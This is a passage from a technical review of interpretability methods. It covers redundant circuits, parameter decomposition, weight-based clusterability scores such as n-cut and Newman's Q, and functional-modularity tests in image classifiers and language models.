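A set of heads can have a low incompleteness score without being the right set. The heads ranked highest by step 5 alone gave the lowest incompleteness, 0.18, but typically included only one known backup. Many different sets of heads can produce a similar drop in a single metric, so a circuit should also reproduce the model's responses to other removals.

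### Several circuits for one task

Redundancy can also make the result depend on the order of the search. Suppose either of two routes can carry the answer. An algorithm that tests the first route deletes it because removing it does no harm. The second route is then essential, so it stays in the circuit. If the algorithm had tested the second route first, it would have deleted that one and kept the first.

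In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of ambiguity in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, such as completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They used four groups of tokens, from rare to common, and a fifth, mixed group. They ran the search three times for each group and model, which gave 75 circuits.

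The circuits for different groups contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But repeated searches within a group also gave different circuits, and connections found only with one group usually helped with the others too, so these differences may not mean that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

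To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules using different components, and the tests did find different mechanisms. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, and they didn't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

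The interchangeable circuits have been compared to biological degeneracy, but they share a large core. If that core achieves nearly all of the performance, many of the other connections may be optional additions rather than alternative routes. To show that two routes are redundant, we would have to disable each one and check that the other preserves the function.

The way we test a circuit can hide these differences. Some tests keep every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including connections the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score may therefore come largely from connections that aren't part of the proposed explanation.

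### Redundant mechanisms lost in decomposition

*Parameter decomposition* explains a network by splitting its weights into simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the activations and adds another. It searches for the smallest set of active pieces that reproduces the network's outputs, so if two mechanisms do the same job, it can leave one of them out.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) propose a test for whether a selected set of network pieces leaves out weights that do the same job as a selected piece. They remove the piece from the full network and then from a reduced version that contains only the selected pieces. If the removal does little harm to the full network but damages the reduced version, some of the discarded weights were probably doing the same job.

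They tried this on a small transformer trained to copy a number while its attention layers were randomly disabled. Either of its two attention layers could do the task alone, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. In a language model, they found preliminary evidence of omissions among the mechanisms for CSS, a language for styling web pages, but found none among those that complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" in Python code.

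The test works only when the compensation is almost complete, so it covers a small fraction of the pieces, and a clean result doesn't prove that nothing is missing. If someone uses the decomposition to erase a fact from a model, deleting every piece it links to the fact could leave another mechanism able to recall it, so they have to check whether the edited model can still produce the fact.

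## Measuring modularity from the weights

Modularity concerns how a whole network divides, rather than what happens when particular components fail. A network has *structural modularity* if its components fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. We can look for such groups in the weights, without running the network. To find out whether the groups do different jobs, we need the tests in the next section.

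### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight between two neurons is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The graph leaves out the neurons' biases. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter across the whole image), and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights between two channels.

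The *normalised cut*, or n-cut, scores a division of this graph into groups:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight leaving the group ÷ total weight attached to the group)

We get the total attached weight by adding up the edge weights of each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

Suppose a network has inputs A and B and outputs C and D. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 1.0, and the other two are 0.1. We group A with C and B with D. The weights on each neuron's edges add up to 1.1, so each group has a total of 2.2, of which 0.2 is on edges to the other group. The n-cut is 0.2 ÷ 2.2 + 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.18. If all four weights are 0.55, each group's total is still 2.2, but 1.1 of it is on edges to the other group, and the n-cut is 1.0.

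Suppose we pick a group at random and then one of its edge ends, with stronger edges more likely to be picked. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that this edge leads to another group. It is 9% in the first network and 50% in the second.

Another common score is *Newman's Q*:

Q = sum over groups of [share of all weight that lies inside the group − (group's share of all attached weight)²]

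The squared term is the share we would expect inside the group if edges joined neurons at random while each neuron kept its total edge weight. Q is 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 for the first network and 0 for the second. More modular networks have a higher Q but a lower n-cut.

### Finding the groups

A network of 1,000 neurons has 2⁹⁹⁹ possible divisions into two groups, so nobody can try them all. Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering*, which usually finds a good division but doesn't guarantee the best one:

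1. Give each neuron a number, then replace it with the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by the strength of the edges.
2. Find the lists of numbers that keep their proportions when we do this and shrink the least. (These are eigenvectors of the graph, and a computer can find them directly.) Strongly connected neurons have similar numbers in such a list.
3. To make k groups, take the k best lists. Each neuron now has k coordinates.
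4. Group the neurons whose coordinates are close together.
5. Calculate the n-cut of the result.

In the first network above, one such list separates the two pairs by giving +1 to A and C and −1 to B and D. After averaging, A's number is (1.0 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) ÷ 1.1 = 0.82, so the numbers shrink only slightly. In the second network, averaging the same list shrinks every number to zero.

### Comparing with shuffled weights

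A low n-cut doesn't show that training produced modules. Suppose a network has four equal-sized layers and all its weights are equal. If we split every layer down the middle, the n-cut is 1.0. If we separate the first two layers from the last two, it is only 0.67, because we cut only the edges between the second and third layers. Any layered network can be divided this way, whatever it has learned.

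Filan and colleagues measure clusterability in two ways. *Absolute clusterability* is higher when the n-cut is lower. *Relative clusterability* compares the network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the layers and the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so if a network is more clusterable than nearly all its shuffled copies, some of its clusterability comes from how training arranged the weights.

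### Results for image classifiers

The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), tested small networks on three sets of images: clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). It *pruned* each network, deleting 90% of the weights during the last part of training, and then divided it into four groups. There were ten networks for each dataset:

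| Dataset | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |

Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Even in the Fashion-MNIST networks, an edge end picked as above had a 47% chance of leading to another group. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

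The 2021 version repeats the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results. For CIFAR-10, it uses a larger convolutional network, VGG-16, and divides it into twelve groups. After ordinary training and pruning, none of the five VGG networks scored as more modular than its shuffled versions. When training also included dropout, all five did. The CIFAR-10 result therefore depends on the training method as well as the images.

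The number of groups matters too. With four, seven or ten groups, most of the pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were more modular than all their shuffled versions, but with two groups none were. The best division into two groups probably separates the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling within layers can't change the total weight that crosses that boundary, so the trained network has no advantage over the shuffled ones.

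Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks that classify photographs into 1,000 classes. This table uses twelve groups and 100 shuffles:

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

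Each network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its shuffles, but in three of them the reduction was tiny. The shuffles of each of these three have such similar n-cuts that even a 1% reduction is statistically significant. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffles have almost the same n-cut as the trained network, so little of its clusterability comes from the arrangement of its learned weights.

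### What clusterability might reflect

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version the network had to give the last digit of the pair's sum, so it would help to process each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles' average for the sums and 0.11 below it for the matching pairs. The larger gap for the sums supports the idea, but with pictures of clothing the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, which barely differ.

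A second experiment used images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000, ten networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and each was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffles. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning, not from the training procedure alone. But random labels have no natural sub-tasks, so a clusterable network doesn't necessarily contain parts with recognisable functions.

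The n-cut can also be low because a network has fragmented. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had an n-cut near zero, apparently because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. Shuffling can cause the same problem. Pruned MNIST networks trained with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero had an average n-cut of 10.1, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.7. Shuffling had probably scattered the few remaining large weights into isolated, easily separated groups. Anyone using these measures should therefore report the group sizes as well as the n-cut.

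### Rescaling changes the graph

As we saw with noisy weights, we can rescale a ReLU neuron (one that turns negative sums into zero) without changing the network's behaviour. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this *neuron-wise rescaling symmetry*. It is a serious problem for the n-cut, because rescaling changes the edge weights but not the function the network computes.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and all eight weights are 0.55. The lowest possible n-cut for two groups is 1.0. We multiply the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, then do the reverse to the second. The first neuron now has edges of 5.5 to the inputs and 0.055 to the outputs, and the second has edges of 0.055 to the inputs and 5.5 to the outputs. Grouping the first neuron with the inputs and the second with the outputs gives an n-cut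 of 0.02. The network now looks almost perfectly modular, even though it gives exactly the same answers as before.

Comparing the network with shuffled copies may not solve this problem, because rescaling also changes the weights being shuffled. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the same rescaling symmetry has undermined measures of how flat the loss is around a network's weights.

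When Filan and colleagues trained networks specifically to be clusterable, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and constant had a combined length of √2. Otherwise, training could have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling neurons. They did not apply this rule in their other experiments, so those n-cuts depend partly on the scales that training produced. A tester could apply the same rule to a finished network before measuring it. Other rules, such as giving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal lengths, may give different n-cuts, so it would be worth trying more than one.

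### Weights that carry no information

Even with a standard scale, a large weight may have no effect. If a neuron's bias is so negative that the neuron never activates, its edges still count in full. So do the weights from a corner pixel that is black in every image. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If two neurons always have the same output and feed into a third with weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, but the graph shows two strong edges.

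### Graphs of transformers

No weights directly connect attention heads and neurons in different layers of a transformer, because these components pass information through the residual stream. If we drew each number in the stream as a node in a graph, almost every component would connect to almost every node.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead measures how well the directions that one component writes to match the directions that a later one reads from. For two neurons, this *coupling coefficient* is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. If one neuron writes along (1, 0) and another reads along (3, 4), it is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Heads read and write in many directions, so for them the formula is:

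C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here θₖₗ is the angle between the reader's direction k and the writer's direction l, and pₖ and qₗ are the shares of the reader's and writer's total squared weight in those directions. If the directions are random, C² averages 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream, so the chance level of C² for GPT-2-small is 1/768. Multiplying all of a component's weights by a constant doesn't change C, and neither does rotating the coordinates that a head uses internally. C is therefore unaffected by the kind of rescaling that changes the n-cut.

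One head can affect a later one in three ways. Two change where the later head attends, and the third changes what it copies. Counting each way separately gives 28,512 possible connections among GPT-2-small's heads. In the trained model, 47% of these were significantly stronger than chance, which was too many for a useful graph. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers between the heads, then ran an algorithm that searches for a way to divide the heads into groups with a high Q.

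The search found five groups of 19 to 38 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Repeating it from different starting points gave values between 0.264 and 0.285, so the division is fairly stable. Each group spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the groups don't just separate early layers from late ones. A Q of this size still needs to be compared with values from shuffled graphs, because a search for the best division will find a positive Q even in a random graph.

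One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help it copy repeated sequences. When Wang mean-ablated the group, the model lost 94.7% of its advantage on the second copy of a random sequence, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Removing only the five induction heads reduced this advantage by 60.8%. Wang concludes that the other 25 contain redundant machinery, but they could also carry out earlier steps in the same process. A comparison with the five induction heads plus 25 random ones would show how much the choice of the other 25 matters.

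The choice of coefficient affects which heads appear connected. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) criticise the composition score, which Wang's coefficient extends to other components. The score emphasises directions with larger weights, and it changed substantially after a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights. Their alternative, the *projection kernel*, gives equal importance to every direction a head uses. For GPT-2-small's heads, which use 64 directions each, it ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (complete overlap).

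Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2-small, the two scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19. Some of this drop is expected, because selecting pairs that are high on either score weakens the correlation. But a graph contains only the strongest pairs, so the two scores could still produce quite different groups. The projection kernel's top pairs included more heads from the indirect-object circuit than the other score's did. Wang objects that the kernel ignores how strongly each direction is used, a reasonable concern when predicting how much one head influences another.

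Wang acknowledges that the map shows which components could communicate, not which do. Some evidence suggests that strong connections are active, at least between neurons. Neuron pairs with a coefficient of 0.5 or more had a median correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by building its graph from activity rather than weights. It uses ten million prompts to link neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions.

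### Information exchanged between parts

A network can also be called modular if its parts exchange little information when it runs. Mutual information between their activations doesn't measure this exchange. Suppose one part of an image model counts umbrellas and another counts puddles. Both counts are higher in photographs of rainy streets, so each can be partly predicted from the other, even if neither part sends anything to the other. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links units whose activations are correlated, and such a graph can't distinguish shared causes from communication. Subtracting everything the input explains would leave nothing, because the input determines all the activations.

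A proposed solution is to intervene. We set part B to values it normally takes, chosen without regard to the current input, and see how part C responds:

exchange = Σ P(b) × P(c | B set to b) × log₂[P(c | B set to b) ÷ P(c)]

P(b) is how often B normally has the value b, and P(c) is how often C has the value c over all the interventions. If C copies a random bit from B, the exchange is 1 bit. If B and C copy the same bit from the input, changing B doesn't affect C, so the exchange is 0, even though their mutual information is 1 bit.

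To score a whole network, we would split it in two in many different ways, measure how much information the two sides exchange in each split, and divide the average by the smallest amount. If the average is 6 bits and the smallest is 2, the score is 3. The formula would also need a correction for size, since a side with only one neuron can't send much information.

This definition would solve several of the problems above. Doubling a neuron's output and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the information it sends. A neuron that never activates sends no information, and one that rarely activates sends little. If later layers respond only to whether a neuron is active, it sends 1 bit when active on half the inputs and 0.08 bits when active on 1% of them. The definition could also apply to a transformer, because it doesn't require direct connections between components.

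However, the formula can miss communication. Suppose C outputs 1 when B's bit differs from a random input bit and 0 when they match. Whatever value we give B, C is 1 half the time, so the measured exchange is 0, even though B's bit changes C's output on every input. Measuring the exchange separately for each input and averaging the results would give the correct value, 1 bit, but that takes many more runs.

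Testing every possible group would take too much computation, as with Tononi and colleagues' measure of degeneracy, and each division needs its own interventions. Estimating the probabilities is just as hard, because a head outputs 64 numbers, and sorting each into ten ranges gives 10⁶⁴ possible combinations. The result also depends on how wide we make the ranges. When parts span several layers, information can pass between them in both directions, and it isn't clear how to combine the two flows. The interventions can also produce combinations of activations that never occur when the network runs normally, as resample ablation can.

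Sampling divisions would give an estimate of the average exchange, and a search algorithm could look for the smallest exchange. Measures that need less computation, including the n-cut, might narrow that search, but someone would first have to check on very small networks that they agree with the full calculation.

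## Measuring modularity from what the parts do

A network has *functional modularity* if it divides into groups of components that do different jobs and that we can damage separately. Groups found in the weights may not meet these conditions, so we have to test what each group does.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. If an injury impairs a patient's speech but not their arithmetic, it is tempting to conclude that the injured region is specialised for speech. A *double dissociation* is stronger evidence. Damage to region A harms one task and spares another, and damage to region B does the reverse. In a neural network, the accuracies might be:

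| Damage | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Group A | 50% | 88% |
| Group B | 87% | 45% |

The result for group A alone is a single dissociation, which may only mean that grammar is the harder task. For example, both tasks might use the same 100 neurons, with grammar needing at least 80 and arithmetic only 40. Removing any 30 would then ruin grammar and spare arithmetic, even though no neuron is specialised. But removing enough neurons to ruin arithmetic would also ruin grammar, so the result for group B rules this explanation out.

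Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has separate modules. In a row of 100 neurons, for example, the contributions to grammar might fall steadily from 100 units to 1, while the contributions to arithmetic rise from 1 to 100. Removing the first 20 neurons takes away 36% of the total contribution to grammar but only 4% of the total contribution to arithmetic, and removing the last 20 does the reverse. Yet no boundary separates grammar neurons from arithmetic neurons, and those in the middle serve both tasks about equally. To discover this, we would have to test groups all along the row, not just the two at the ends.

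*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) also cites evidence that studies of single injuries can mislead, even when they find a double dissociation. Redundancy is one possible reason, since damaging one of two interchangeable groups may have no effect.

### Learning a mask for each subtask

Ablation tests which components a network needs for a task. A *weight mask* tests which of its weights are enough. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) used masks to look for functional modules in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, and Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used a variant that works as follows:

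1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score, and set all but the highest-scoring 5% of weights to zero.
3. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, until the surviving weights do one subtask as well as possible.
4. Repeat this for another subtask and compare the locations of the surviving weights.

If the masks for two subtasks keep weights in different parts of the network, those parts may be specialised. However, choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, and it can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a network with random weights. Béna and Goodman therefore checked that their masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

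Redundancy complicates the interpretation of masks, as it does the search for circuits, because two subtasks that could share a mechanism may get different masks. Repeating the search from different starting scores would show how much the masks vary for the same subtask.

### Testing groups against random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters with a low normalised cut have distinct functions. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers using either the weights between neurons or the correlations between their activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

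They measured *importance* by removing a group of neurons and recording how far accuracy fell. They measured *coherence*, the degree to which a group's neurons work on the same thing, in several ways. One was the range of damage across classes. If removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on cats and 2 on lorries, the range is 28, which suggests that the group helps to recognise cats. Another was how strongly the group responds to an image that a computer has adjusted step by step to activate it. If one image can strongly activate the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features.

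This table compares the groups with random ones. For each group, Hod and colleagues calculated 2x ÷ (x + μ), where x is the group's result and μ is the average result for its random groups, then averaged these values over the groups. A value of 1 means no difference from random, and the maximum is 2.

| Network | Clustered by | Importance | Class coherence | Feature coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
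| Small network, digits | weights | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small network, digits | activations | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, 1,000 classes | weights | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, 1,000 classes | activations | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |

Removing one of these groups affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. But the neurons in most groups responded to related features more than random neurons did. A group might, for example, detect stripes, which help to recognise both zebras and tigers. The 1.33 is less impressive than it looks, because clustering by activations selects neurons that tend to be active together, which a single image should be able to activate.

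In the CIFAR-10 networks, Hod and colleagues found that the average group mattered less than a random one, but also that there were more highly important groups than chance would produce. Both can be true if a few groups are vital and the rest do very little. Hod and colleagues recommend clustering for finding groups that deserve closer study, since it doesn't identify what a group does. Clustering based on the weights alone worked about as well for this as clustering based on the activations.

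### Grouping neurons by their causes or their effects

Neurons that respond to the same inputs don't necessarily have the same effect on the output. Suppose an animal classifier has four neurons:

| Neuron | Responds to | Raises the score for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stripes | zebra |
| 2 | stripes | tiger |
| 3 | hooves | zebra |
| 4 | whiskers | tiger |

Grouping the neurons by what activates them puts neurons 1 and 2 together, but grouping them by what they affect puts 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

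Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found this kind of disagreement in 249 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used two *upstream* measures of similarity between neurons, based on how the neurons' activations vary together across images and how the neurons respond to small changes in an image. Their two *downstream* measures were based on the neurons' effects on the output and on how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation. They used each measure with and without normalisation, making eight in total, and for each of the eight they searched for the grouping with the highest Newman's Q.

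The upstream measures mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families had little agreement with each other. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it may reflect the measures more than what the networks learned.

Whether to group neurons by their inputs or by their effects depends on the claim being made. Grouping by inputs helps to predict which neurons a blurred image will disturb, whereas grouping by effects helps to remove a network's ability to recognise tigers without affecting its ability to recognise zebras.

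Lange and colleagues also found that a high Q can be a sign of redundancy. Dropout raised Q more than the other training methods they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, while the number of groups hardly changed. This copying makes groups easy to find without making their functions any more separate. It may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

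### How much separation produces specialisation

Béna and Goodman (2025) tested directly whether structural modules become functional ones. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each, with every neuron connected to all the others in its module. Each module received an image of a different digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

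A module can have up to 25 × 25 = 625 connections to the other. If a fraction p of these is present in each direction, then:

Q = (1 − p) ÷ [2 × (1 + p)]

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 125 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.50 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: they trained a separate network to identify each digit from one module's activations.
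- *Ablation*: they trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules, then silenced one module to see which digit the readout got wrong.
- *Correlation*: they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's activations stayed.

They corrected each score for its baseline and subtracted the module's score for one digit from its score for the other. For example, suppose a probe on one module identifies that module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the corrected scores are (90 − 10) ÷ 90 = 0.89 and (40 − 10) ÷ 90 = 0.33, and the difference is 0.56. If the other module gives the same result with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

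On all three measures, the modules were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. This may be because even a Q of 0.41 leaves 63 connections in each direction, as the table shows, when the task needs only one bit, and nothing in the training discouraged the modules from sending more.

The modules also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one digit then helped to predict the other. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits on its own. In networks where each module had its own output, one module often determined every decision while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a form of specialisation, but their measures don't detect it because they assess only which digit a module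 represents.

Specialisation also changed while a network was processing an input. In highly connected networks it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a measurement at one moment might not hold for the whole process.

These are tiny networks with two modules whose boundaries Béna and Goodman chose in advance. The results show that a fairly high Q doesn't guarantee functional modules, but they don't show that functional modules need a high Q. Groups of neurons that span both modules could also specialise.

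### Forty-six tasks in language models

In August 2026, researchers at MIT published *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which looks for functional groups in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They tested the models on 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 tasks about the physical world and 9 about people. Neuroscientists associate each of the four domains with a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner.

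Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's importance by *attribution patching*:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the right answer's lead over the alternative grows per unit of the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the lead of "are", its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The attribution approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt, without a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. It is exact only if the lead changes linearly with the activation.

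They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the *Jaccard overlap* between tasks, which is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 460, which is less than a quarter of each set. Tasks in different domains share about 120, compared with about 2 for random sets.

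The researchers then tested every ordered pair of tasks. They ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of the neurons selected for the other task with their values on the alternative prompt. This table gives the average fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Neurons selected for | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall on tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
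|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation from the other domains. The ablation result for social reasoning is in the same direction but is not statistically significant.

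In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band and silenced the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time. The model explained the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes without its language neurons, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions without its physical reasoning neurons.

The damage depends heavily on what replaces the neurons' activations. The alternative prompt's activations push the model towards the wrong answer, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson described. With mean ablation, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 8.0 points on formal tasks and 1.8 on physical ones, compared with 32.9 and 14.9 when the alternative prompt's activations were used. The damage was still larger within domains than across them. But the model could evidently do most of these tasks without the information in the selected neurons, so other neurons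 must also contribute or be able to take over.

The separation also weakens as the groups get larger. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5% (14.1% against 10.2%). Chance explains only part of the overlap at 5%, because two random sets of that size would overlap by about 2.6%. The domains therefore seem to have small, fairly distinct groups of highly important neurons and to share many less important ones.

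These results look very different from Li and Subramani's, which showed that removing a task's own circuit did little more harm than removing another task's. The choice of components may explain much of the difference. Li and Subramani removed attention heads and whole layers of neurons. The MIT study found neurons for all four domains in the same middle and late layers, so removing a whole layer would damage several domains together. The models, tasks and kinds of ablation also differed, so it would be worth testing both sizes of component on the same model.

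### Could wording or format explain the overlap?

Physical reasoning prompts mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these words might produce the same four groups without doing any reasoning.

To test this, the MIT researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by their neurons. They measured how well each grouping matched the four domains with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Grouping by neurons scored 0.78. The best of four text-based measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and vocabulary overlap scored 0.12. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. However, this effect was much smaller after allowing for sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than after allowing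 for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning may therefore explain a good part, but not all, of the overlap.

They also ran GPT-2-small on the same prompts. It does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers argue that if vocabulary alone produced the groups, the same groups should have appeared in GPT-2. This evidence helps, but GPT-2 often gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so its attributions on those tasks may be mostly noise, which could also hide groups based on vocabulary.

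Prompt format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two worked examples followed by a question. Attribution patching partly controls for this. Both prompts in a pair use the same template, so a neuron that responds only to the template has the same activation on both and scores zero. But a neuron that helps turn a decision into a one-word label after "Answer:" would score highly on all seven tasks, regardless of their subject.

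There is some evidence against this explanation. Arithmetic problems written in digits and in words relied on many of the same neurons, although they look different. Three of the social tasks also give two worked examples, so one could check whether these share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do. A better test would be to put tasks from every domain into each of several templates and check whether tasks share more neurons when they have the same domain or the same template.

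### Methods that assume separate groups

The MIT researchers chose the four domains in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead developed a method that finds neuron groups and the topics they respond to at the same time. It starts with a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each of many texts, relative to that neuron's usual activity. It then sorts both the neurons and the texts into a chosen number of groups and pairs them up, so that one group of neurons might go with texts about cookery. The aim is to maximise:

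score = average activation within the paired groups × balance between group sizes

The balance term prevents the method from making one huge group and several tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

In Qwen2.5-3B, with five groups, this gave a score of 56.9, compared with 34.6 for the best of five standard clustering methods. But the other methods weren't designed to maximise this score, so the result shows that the algorithm works, not that the model contains five modules. The average activation within groups also rises with the number of groups, from 0.53 with five to 1.11 with twenty, probably because smaller groups are easier to fit. Shuffling each neuron's activations across the texts and rerunning the algorithm would show how high a score it can reach when there are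 no modules to find.

The method also puts every neuron in exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap, whatever the model is like. A neuron that is equally active on maths and code has to go in one group or the other. Yu and colleagues say this finds each neuron's primary function, and suggest using its activations afterwards to find others. The method groups neurons by what activates them, and the work of Lange and colleagues gives reason to doubt that neurons grouped this way have similar effects. Ablating each group and measuring the damage on every topic would test both points.

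### Replacing, repairing and reusing a module

An engineer would want more than a double dissociation: the ability to repair and replace modules one at a time. According to *Allocating structure to function*, a paper on brain plasticity and natural selection, the theory that the mind consists of many specialised modules also depends on each one being separately modifiable.

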